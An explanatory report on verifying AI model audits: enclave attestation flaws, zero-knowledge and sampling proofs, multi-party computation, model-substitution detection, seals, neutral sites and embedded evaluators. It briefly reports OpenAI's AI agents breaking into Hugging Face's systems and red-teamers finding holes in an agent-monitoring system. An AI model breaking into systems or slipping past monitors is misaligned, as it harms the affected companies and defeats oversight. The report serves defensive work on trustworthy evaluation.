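Auditors also learn about flaws late. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, but the public did not hear until April 2026. An auditor who ran a test in the meantime had no reason to distrust the hardware's report. If a transparency log records the chip type and firmware version of every audit, others can later identify the affected audits and stop relying on their scores, though they cannot make leaked questions secret again.

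Developers have to manage their own key brokers with similar care. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack, in which a thief restarts a retired enclave with a known flaw. The chip accurately reports the old enclave's measurement, and if the developer forgot to remove that measurement from its approved list, the broker releases the key to the weights.

### Does it help to know where the machine is?

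An attestation identifies the software and the type of chip, but not the machine's location. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden shows that this matters even when the encrypted connection is tied to the attestation. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker can divert a user from the intended server to a compromised machine without the user noticing. None of seven methods of tying the connection to the attestation prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

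An auditor should therefore check which machine it has reached as well as what the machine is running. Chuang and colleagues report that some enclave operators began to introduce proof of location after TEE.fail. Most of these operators are cryptocurrency networks, which anyone could join with a machine at home. The proof shows that a processor is in a recognised cloud data centre. A stricter version accepts only individual processors known to be in a secure place.

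With proof of location, AVERI would have known that its prompts were going to a Google data centre. That rules out physical tampering by an outsider, but not by Google. The evidence also has to come from someone who can see the machine, which usually means the cloud company. A list of approved processors is more useful if an independent person has inspected them and sealed the servers, so that nobody can add an interposer afterwards.

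### Hosting by a company with no stake

The 2024 trial ran in Microsoft's cloud, which neither participant owned. This makes the assumption about collusion somewhat more plausible, because the developer cannot attach equipment to the server unless it persuades the cloud company, bribes an employee or breaks in.

De Meulemeester and colleagues list other ways an attacker could get access. A contractor might have a pass to the server room, someone might alter a memory module during delivery, or a government might order the operator to cooperate. Even a company with no interest in the result is vulnerable to all of these.

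Most of the largest cloud companies have a stake in an AI developer. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. An auditor could choose a cloud with no stake in the developer it is testing, but that cloud would need suitable GPUs, and the developer would have to agree to move its weights there.

A developer that runs its model in a cloud company's enclave should keep control of the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key is stored in the cloud company's key service, the company could use it to decrypt the weights without accessing the enclave.

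### Using several manufacturers at once

If no single manufacturer deserves complete trust, the parties could repeat the audit on Intel, AMD and Amazon enclaves, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. A forger would then have to break every enclave but a thief, as they acknowledge, only one, because each holds a full copy of the weights and questions. Suppose an attacker has a probability *q* of breaking any one of *k* types of enclave, and success against one makes success against another no more likely. Then

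P(forging every result) = qᵏ

P(stealing the secrets) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With *q* = 10%, using one enclave carries a 10% risk that an attacker forges the results and a 10% risk that the secrets leak. With three enclaves, the risk that an attacker forges all the results falls to 0.1%, but the risk that the secrets leak rises to 27.1%.

The gain in integrity also depends on how people use the results. A regulator that accepts a score only if all three enclaves agree gets the full benefit, but a customer who believes whichever attestation the developer shows can still be deceived by a single forgery.

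In practice the risks are not independent. TEE.fail used the same kind of interposer against Intel and AMD, so an operator with the equipment to break one would already have much of what it needs to break the other. If all the enclaves use NVIDIA GPUs, they also share any flaw in those GPUs.

The right number of manufacturers therefore depends on what the parties most need to protect. Using enclaves from several manufacturers makes sense for a public benchmark run on an open-weight model, where nothing is secret and only the score matters. When the questions and weights are secret, one well-chosen enclave is safer. The auditor could still run some public questions on a second make of enclave and compare the answers. This would expose a host that used a different model for every question, but not one that switched models only for the secret questions. The developer would also have to trust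 both enclaves with its weights.

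## What can be verified without trusting special hardware?

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge an audit score. A cryptographic proof can prevent this, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, whatever chip produced it. Statistical checks need less computation but give weaker evidence. Most of these methods still let the developer read the auditor's questions, and those that keep the questions hidden are far slower than an enclave.

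### Proving a score without showing the weights

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how a developer can prove a test score in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check, and requires no exchange of messages between the two parties. In outline, the procedure is:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights. Like a hash, this value fixes the weights without revealing them.
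2. The developer runs the committed model on a public set of questions.
3. For each answer, it produces a proof that the committed weights and this question lead to this answer.
4. It calculates the score and packages it with the proofs and the commitment.
5. Anyone can check the proofs and confirm that the score follows from the answers.

The developer can later use the same commitment to prove that a customer's answer came from the tested weights. This proof relies only on mathematics, whereas *Attestable Audits* uses signatures from an enclave.

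*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) extends the idea to training. The developer commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask whether the data include, for example, certain copyrighted images, and the developer returns the answer with another proof. This would help an auditor who suspects that its test questions have leaked into the training data, because the developer could not leave incriminating files out of the search. But the paper's experiments used image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, and training a large language model takes vastly more computation.

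### Why is a proof easier to check than the computation?

A language model spends most of its time multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying tables X and W gives Y. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can pick a random list of numbers, r, and test whether

Yr = X(Wr)

The two sides always match if Y is correct, and match only by chance if any entry is wrong. For tables with 8,192 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 550 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while this test takes about 200 million.

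To keep W hidden from the checker, the developer commits to the numbers in the computation and proves that its responses to random challenges are consistent with the commitments. It gets each challenge by hashing its earlier commitments, so it cannot choose Y after learning r. For steps other than multiplication, such as turning scores into probabilities, the developer proves that each input and output appear together in an agreed table.

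Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot, because the proof has to account for nearly every intermediate number the model computes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves the output of models with about 32 billion parameters. For one text of 16,384 tokens, the system has to commit to about 600 billion numbers and prove about 700 billion table lookups.

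### What is the largest model proved so far?

Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, appears to be the largest language model with published proving times. Anthropic tested its prototype, FlashProve, on this model and released the code on 2 November 2026. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that it was running a separate system for checking outputs in production. The company has not announced plans to use FlashProve for Claude.

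Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

Llama 4 Maverick's computations are easier to prove than its size suggests, because the model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. The table uses Solberg's figures to compare FlashProve with Sable and with zkLLM, an earlier system from 2024.

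| System | Parameters used per token | Tokens proved | GPU | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | 16.2 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | No |

FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM per token and parameter used, although part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. Another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). A start-up called Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Infobae notes that Attestable has not published its code.

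Proving still takes much more computation than running the model. FlashProve needed 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as standard software needed to process the same text. Solberg puts Sable's overhead at 41 to 50 times, or about 90 times when compared with a faster standard engine.

For an audit, though, the total can be small. Suppose the AI Security Institute wants proof of a model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, which is enough for the letter of an answer. If each question fills the 1,024-token window, one H100 would take

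1,000 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 9,300 seconds

or about 2.6 hours, plus the 39 minutes for the commitment. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, this costs about $10. The proofs take up 19 GB, and one processor core could check them all in under six hours. That is affordable for an occasional audit, but a developer that wanted to prove every answer to every customer would need dozens of times as many GPUs.

### What does the proof leave out?

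Cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers, but models normally use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each step. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove the output of a version of the model converted to whole numbers. Solberg reports that the most likely next token differs between FlashProve's version and the 16-bit original at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions, depending on the text.

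Such differences build up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, an answer of 100 tokens would match throughout with a probability of

0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09%

Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic scored 192 answers from ordinary software, and none matched the converted model's first choice at every position. A developer that wants to prove its customers' answers exactly would therefore have to serve the converted model and lose some quality. Sable's version of one 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.8% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. An audit of the converted model also covers the original only approximately, as with the compressed model in the Cambridge prototype.

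FlashProve can check every token of a stored answer, but only under a looser rule that tolerates some deviation from the model's first choice. It doesn't check random sampling or detect whether someone has cut an answer short. Sable covers the whole answer, including the sampling and the point where the model stops, but Solberg warns that each proof reveals a little about the weights and that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them. A test with 1,000 questions would give an auditor about a twentieth of the proofs needed. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic acknowledges that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

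Software mistakes are another risk. Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol, but does not promise that the running code exactly matches the verified version. A bug in the proof generator cannot make a correct checker accept a false answer, but it could leak the model's weights.

The auditor also needs a trustworthy source for the commitment. If the developer alone says which commitment belongs to the model it sells, it could commit to a safer model instead and give valid proofs of that model's answers. To rule this out, the developer could enter the commitment in a transparency log before the test, then use the same commitment to prove its answers to customers afterwards.

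The most serious limitation for an auditor is that the developer sees the questions. Only the developer has the weights, so it has to run the model and construct the proof. The proof can hide the questions from the public, but not from the developer. If the auditor sends the questions only after the developer has committed to its weights, the developer cannot adapt that model to them, but it could still train its next model on them. Revealing the questions is acceptable for mathematics problems that a program can generate in any quantity, but not for a government's questions about biological weapons.

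### Hiding both the weights and the questions

Secure multi-party computation can hide the material on both sides without an enclave. The two millionaires, for instance, could compare their fortunes by exchanging messages between their own computers. One common method splits every secret number into random-looking shares. For a weight w and a number x from a question, all calculated modulo a large number:

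w = w₁ + w₂

x = x₁ + x₂

The institute's computer holds w₁ and x₁, and the developer's computer holds w₂ and x₂. Neither computer can work out the other party's secret from its own shares. To add two secret numbers, each computer simply adds its shares. Multiplication is harder:

wx = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂

The two middle terms combine shares from different computers, so the computers have to exchange disguised messages to calculate them. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, and steps such as finding the largest of several numbers need even more messages.

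The system that Duddu and He cite works this way and needs five minutes per token. If its 7-billion-parameter model normally produces 50 tokens per second, the protected version is 15,000 times slower. An answer of 100 tokens would take more than eight hours. A test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about three and a half days, and longer if the questions were long. Such a test is possible for a small model, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would take far longer.

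The protocols that need the least computation also assume that both parties follow the rules. A developer that breaks them might change the result, so the parties need extra checks. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that once a system can hide the questions, verifying the answers takes little extra computation. They report a method about 15 times as fast as a zero-knowledge proof for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. An auditor would still have to check whether a fast protocol protects both parties, since many designs hide only the user's questions and let the servers see the weights.

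Homomorphic encryption avoids the constant messages. The institute encrypts its questions in a form that still allows calculation. The developer runs its model on them without being able to read them, and returns an encrypted answer that only the institute can open. The weights never leave the developer's computers. But each operation on encrypted numbers takes many ordinary ones, and Trask and colleagues rule the method out for large models as too slow. Encryption also does not show which weights the developer used, so the institute would need a separate proof of that, which would require more computation.

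### Can an outsider recognise a model from its answers?

An auditor can test a running service without any cooperation from the company behind it. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. They send the same prompts to both many times, because a model chooses its words partly at random. If x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the API, and k measures how similar two texts are, the difference between the two sources is

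MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

E stands for an average over many answers. If the copy and the API run the same model, an answer from the copy is as similar to one from the API as to another from the copy, so the result is close to zero.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change in the model. Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test would flag one or two of the 31 on average even if all of them ran the published weights unchanged. The test cannot show why a service differs. The service may have switched to a cheaper model, compressed the weights, or made a mistake in its software.

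A company can make detection much harder by using the cheaper model for only a share f of requests. The difference in the equation is then multiplied by f², and the auditor needs roughly 1/f² times as many answers. If the company substituted 10% of the time, ten answers per prompt would become about 1,000. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based on text alone have trouble detecting this tactic and mild compression. A company that recognises the test prompts can also send only those to the real model. Checking token probabilities gives stronger evidence, but many APIs don't return them.

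The auditor of a proprietary model has no trusted copy to compare with the deployed one. However, while the model is in an enclave for the audit, the auditor could collect many answers to ordinary, non-secret prompts and later compare the deployed model's answers with them. This comparison is cheap enough to repeat every week. It could expose a complete switch to another model, but would probably miss a small change or one limited to a rare subject.

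### Recomputing a sample of the answers

An inspector who has the weights can repeat some of a service's computations and compare the results. Even honest results may differ slightly, because a GPU rounds numbers as it works. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits. It can add the same three numbers in two ways:

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and even the same GPU may change the order when it handles more requests at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the order can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may also differ. The inspector therefore cannot simply demand an identical answer.

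One solution is to compare the model's activations and allow for small differences. In *TOPLOC*, a 2025 paper by Ong and colleagues, the service records a short fingerprint of the activations for every 32 tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full record. The inspector already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one.

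In tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, but this does not establish that its error rate is zero.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) can work from the text alone, provided that the service and the inspector use the same seed for their random choices. The model gives each possible token i a score, ℓᵢ, and the seed supplies a random number, gᵢ, for each one. The service chooses the token with the highest total. If it chose token t, the inspector recomputes the scores and calculates

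gap = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + gₜ)

The gap is zero if the inspector's computation selects the same token. Rounding occasionally produces a small gap, while a different model tends to produce more and larger ones. Given 300 tokens from each of two randomly chosen runs, one from the original model and one from a copy compressed to 4 bits, DiFR could tell which was which more than 99.9% of the time. A version of DiFR that compares fingerprints of the activations needed only two tokens.

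The number of checks depends on how much cheating the inspector wants to catch. If 1% of answers come from the wrong model and a check always detects them, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of random checks an inspector needs to detect a given rate of cheating is about the same for a service that gives a million answers a day as for one that gives a billion. But more checks also mean a higher chance of a false alarm. If rounding makes an honest answer fail once in 1,000 checks, there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. The inspector should repeat a failed check and look for a pattern before accusing anyone.

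Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the inspector needs the weights, the full text and the random seed, and that customers of a closed model lack whichever of these the developer keeps hidden. The developer could run the check itself, but outsiders would have to trust it. Alternatively, an enclave could hold the weights and recheck a sample of the answers, which would require far less protected hardware than running the whole service in enclaves. The service would have to record each answer before learning which answers the enclave will check, and customers would need receipts to confirm that nothing was missing from the record.

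### Sampling parts of a proof

Researchers are also trying to reduce the compute that cryptographic proofs require by proving only randomly chosen parts of a computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested this with models up to Llama 2 70B, though the result for the largest model comes from a single run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a server running a 7-billion-parameter model commits to every step in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a randomly chosen path through the model. A full proof for the same model with zkLLM took 388 seconds. However, each check also reveals some of the weights to the customer, so the method in its current form does not suit proprietary models.

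Song's design (independent of Anthropic, despite its name) hides the weights and leaves the service's normal floating-point software unchanged. It proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding in each. It could therefore avoid the mismatch between the converted model and the real one.

The required sample is larger than in an ordinary spot check, because the developer generates the random choices by hashing its own commitment. If it dislikes the choices, it can change the commitment slightly and try again in private. Suppose half of the steps are wrong and the proof samples 105 of them. The chance that the sample misses every wrong step is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. If the developer can make 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is at most

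2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

or about one in two trillion. An auditor who chose the sample after the commitment would give the developer only one attempt, and 20 steps would already reduce the chance to one in a million.

This protection applies only when the share of computation skipped reaches a chosen threshold. At Song's default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 samples instead of 105 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. The implementation is also at an early stage. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. A demonstration with a 30-billion-parameter model was much faster, but it used public weights.

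### Comparing the methods

| Method | What stays secret, and from whom | What the evidence shows | Who must be trusted | Cost compared with plain inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer | The measured software ran and produced this result | The chip makers, whoever can reach the machine, and whoever reviewed the code | About 1% to 40% slower |
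| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights from everyone except the developer, who sees the questions | The committed, converted model gives the checked tokens | Whoever vouches for the commitment and the checking software | 72 to 94 times the GPU time in FlashProve |
| Multi-party computation | The weights and questions from the other party | The agreed calculation took place, if the protocol checks for cheating | Each party to follow the rules, unless the protocol enforces them | Roughly 15,000 times slower for a 7-billion-parameter model |
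| Homomorphic encryption | The questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor | Nothing about which model ran | The developer to use the right model | Too slow for large models |
| Model-substitution test | The weights from the auditor; the service sees the prompts | The answers resemble those of a reference model | Whoever supplied the reference | The price of the test requests |
| Recomputation | Nothing from the inspector, but outsiders need not see the weights or text | The sampled answers match the named weights, allowing for rounding | The inspector and whoever records the answers | Less than rerunning the sampled answers from scratch |

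None of the alternatives can yet keep both sides' material secret and run as fast as an enclave. If the questions must stay secret and the model is large, the auditor still needs an enclave or a trusted person.

An auditor could combine an enclave with a zero-knowledge proof. The enclave would run the test and produce a proof that a model with a given commitment achieved a given score on questions with a given hash. Someone who attached an interposer to the server could still steal the questions and weights, but could not forge a score, because the proof does not depend on the chip's signing key. The institute would need 70 to 90 times the normal amount of computation, which could be worthwhile for a short test that will influence whether a dangerous model is released. Neither FlashProve nor the Gemini pilots tried the combination, and the software that produces the proof would add to the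 code that both parties have to review.

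## What do neutral sites, physical seals, inspectors and contracts add?

The operator of a server could tamper with the hardware and steal the secrets inside. To prevent this, the parties need a server that is hard to open, a building that neither controls, or a person who watches the machine. They could also accept the risk and rely on contracts and the law to deter tampering.

### What does a seal promise?

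Tamper-evident equipment, such as a server with a numbered seal over its screws, shows if someone has opened it. Tamper-resistant equipment is hard to open, and some of it erases the keys it holds if someone breaks in.

A seal protects a test's score better than it protects the secrecy of the questions. Suppose the AI Security Institute runs a biology test on a sealed server and later finds the seal broken. It can discard the score and repeat the test, but it cannot make the questions secret again. It also knows from the broken seal that it needs new questions, which is useful because some interposer attacks leave no electronic trace. The seal works only if it is examined by someone who knows what the original looked like, since a determined operator could replace it with a copy.

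Engineers already grade sealed equipment. FIPS 140-3, the American and Canadian standard for modules that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels of physical protection:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, or locks that are hard to pick |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens a cover or door |
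| 4 | An envelope that detects a break-in from any side and erases the keys |

The sealed modules that banks use to protect card payment keys are small and rarely need opening. But a server with eight GPUs gives off several kilowatts of heat, so its walls need openings for cooling air or liquid as well as for network cables, and technicians have to open it when a part fails.

### Sealed boxes for AI chips

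*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a proposed design, FlexHEG, in which each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Several AI chips could also share one enclosure. The guarantee processor encrypts and signs the data that leave the enclosure, and its firmware can enforce rules on what the AI chip does.

If someone tries to break in, a tamper-detection circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key for signing statements. An attacker who opened the box would therefore not get the key needed to forge reports, whereas the TEE.fail researchers got such a key from Intel's processors. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses, but false alarms would then be expensive. With one false alarm a year for every 1,000 chips, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year.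 The circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The recent interposer attacks target the main memory next to the server's processor, and a box around the GPU would not protect that memory. The weights and questions would therefore have to stay encrypted until they were inside the box.

The parties would also have to trust whoever made the box. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that one company could make the enclosure and another the guarantee processor. The processor's maker could publish its design, and inspectors could compare the design with scans of randomly selected chips. This comparison would be easier for a small processor than for a GPU, which has tens of billions of transistors.

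FlexHEG was only a design when these reports appeared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which recommends the idea, calls FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". Engineers have built and attacked sealed modules that store cryptographic keys for decades, but those modules are much smaller than an AI server and give off much less heat.

### One measuring device for two suspicious parties

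Arms-control specialists have long worked on a similar problem. The host, a country that has agreed to dismantle a nuclear warhead, must prove to foreign inspectors that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design. Radiation detectors could confirm this, but their readings would also reveal secrets. The usual remedy is an information barrier, which *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes as an electronic or software layer that hides the raw measurements and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

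An enclave that releases a single score works much like an information barrier and has the same weakness. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that an information barrier shifts the problem from the warhead to the barrier. The host must ensure that the device leaks nothing, which specialists call certification. The inspector must ensure that its output is accurate, which they call authentication.

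These two checks conflict, because a party that examines the device can also alter it. Under New START, the arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining it and partly taking it apart while an inspector was present. The host also stored the equipment between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) predicts that a future treaty with direct measurements of warheads will need stricter authentication than this.

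Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, worked on the problem together from 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians as the host, British specialists as the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead. The two countries designed their information barrier jointly and kept it simple so that specialists from both sides could understand how it worked. A finished unit could still be altered, so under their approach the host supplies several identical units, and the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which ones to take apart.

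Suppose the host supplies ten units and has doctored two. The inspectors use one and dismantle four others. The host gets away with it only if the unit in use is doctored and the four dismantled units are not:

(2/10) × C(8,4) / C(9,4) = 0.2 × 70/126 ≈ 11%

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. Doctoring more or fewer units would lower the host's chance of success. If dismantling always reveals the changes, the inspectors have a 67% chance of finding at least one doctored unit, so the host would be taking a large risk for a small chance of success.

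An AI auditor could likewise choose a server at random from thousands and have someone open a few of the others. This would work poorly if the developer ran the data centre. An attacker can install the latest interposer in minutes, so the developer could wait until the auditor had chosen and then install one on that server. Someone would have to guard the server from the moment it was chosen until the end of the test.

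The hardware is also far harder to check. Two national laboratories can build a radiation detector and a small computer together and understand both, but a developer and an auditor have to buy their GPUs from a manufacturer whose firmware is closed. Taking a server apart would reveal an extra circuit board but not a flaw in the chip's memory encryption. An auditor also usually needs more detail to judge a model than the simple "pass" that is enough to identify a warhead.

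Two ideas from this field transfer better. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* proposes a measurement that records only counts, not the detailed spectrum, so there is less to hide and no digital recording device to authenticate. Software in an enclave could likewise avoid collecting activations that the test does not need. The second idea is a way to ensure that the reference warhead, with which inspectors compare the rest, is genuine. Inspectors could arrive unannounced at a random launch site and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. An auditor could similarly pick a production server without notice and have trusted software hash the weights in use, which would make it difficult for a developer to prepare a special model for the test.

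### Testing at a neutral site

The parties could also run the test at a site neither of them owns, in an arrangement similar to escrow. The developer sends its weights and the auditor sends its questions. The site's staff run the test, report the score and delete everything. In some machine-learning competitions, entrants already submit models for the organiser to score on hidden questions, but the organiser rarely needs to protect those models from theft.

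A neutral site removes the developer's easy physical access to the server. But the parties must rely on the site's staff, its security and its promise to delete the data, and that promise is as hard to verify as a no-logging agreement. Running an enclave at the site would help, because staff would have to attack the hardware to read the secrets.

Copying a large model takes little time. A model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in

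(2 × 10¹² × 8) / 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes. Getting the model to run is harder. A developer's inference code may depend on its own network, its own scheduling software and, in Google's case, its own chips. Its filters, tools and routing rules run on other systems. The site would have to reproduce all of this or test something that differs from the commercial service. It would also need enough GPUs for the largest model, which might stand idle between audits.

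A site with several companies' weights would be an obvious target for thieves. Evaluators attract attackers even when they hold no weights. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models can act on their own, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

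*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls for a pilot facility of limited scope, which would be a sensible way to find out what such a site costs. Beers and Toner are more sceptical of the routine use of physical facilities. They say that such facilities, like long legal agreements, make outside research hard to scale.

The alternative is to bring the neutral party to the model. An inspector could take charge of a locked room in the developer's data centre, check and seal the servers, and take responsibility for deleting the logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar practice in mergers, where a "clean team" studies the other company's secrets in a "clean room" and stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

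### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman each promised to give outside evaluators desks in their companies' offices, with Altman promising "employee-like access". The promises followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An enclave gives auditors no information about the earlier stages of a model's development or about the company's procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

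Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees were working at Anthropic by 15 October. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares three of these arrangements, using the Reuters report, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

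| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Substantive talks only with approved employees, unless OpenAI is told | OpenAI approves the team and any further access |
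| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms are closer to what Altman promised than OpenAI's are. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticised OpenAI for not giving any assessor access to Slack, where its employees talk to one another. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

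The scope is also narrow. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one large training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work resembles consulting more than auditing. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer the questions it set out to study.

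The published results do not yet show how much the desks help. METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, but it had also reviewed earlier Anthropic reports as an outsider. The better evidence comes from shorter visits. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that no test of a model's answers would have uncovered. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March.

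Inspectors inside a company also have too much to read. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and Mother Jones reports that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators wrote that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

### Whose secrets do embedded evaluators protect?

An enclave controls what leaves the machine, but visiting evaluators can remember what they see, so Anthropic uses binding agreements to control what they disclose. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Even with these agreements, Anthropic withholds the model architecture by default because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. An interface in an enclave could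 complement the agreements by letting evaluators test some claims about the model without seeing its architecture.

Redactions are a form of egress control, but the developer sees the finding before deciding what to remove, so it can be tempted to call an embarrassing fact a trade secret. Anthropic's agreement reduces that temptation by fixing the categories of permitted redactions in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. At OpenAI, Transluce's full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside management will have the evidence behind a redacted conclusion.

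Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that something was missing but not whether it mattered.

These arrangements do much less to protect the auditor's secrets. Transluce will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. It can bring some of its own tests, but the questions would be as exposed to OpenAI as they are through an API. An auditor that has to hide its questions would still need an enclave, even when working on site.

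### Can contracts and laws do most of the work?

Companies already share valuable secrets under contract with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that AI developers can do the same. Contracts also cover things no chip can check, such as whether staff may speak freely. They need no new hardware, so they work for the largest models today.

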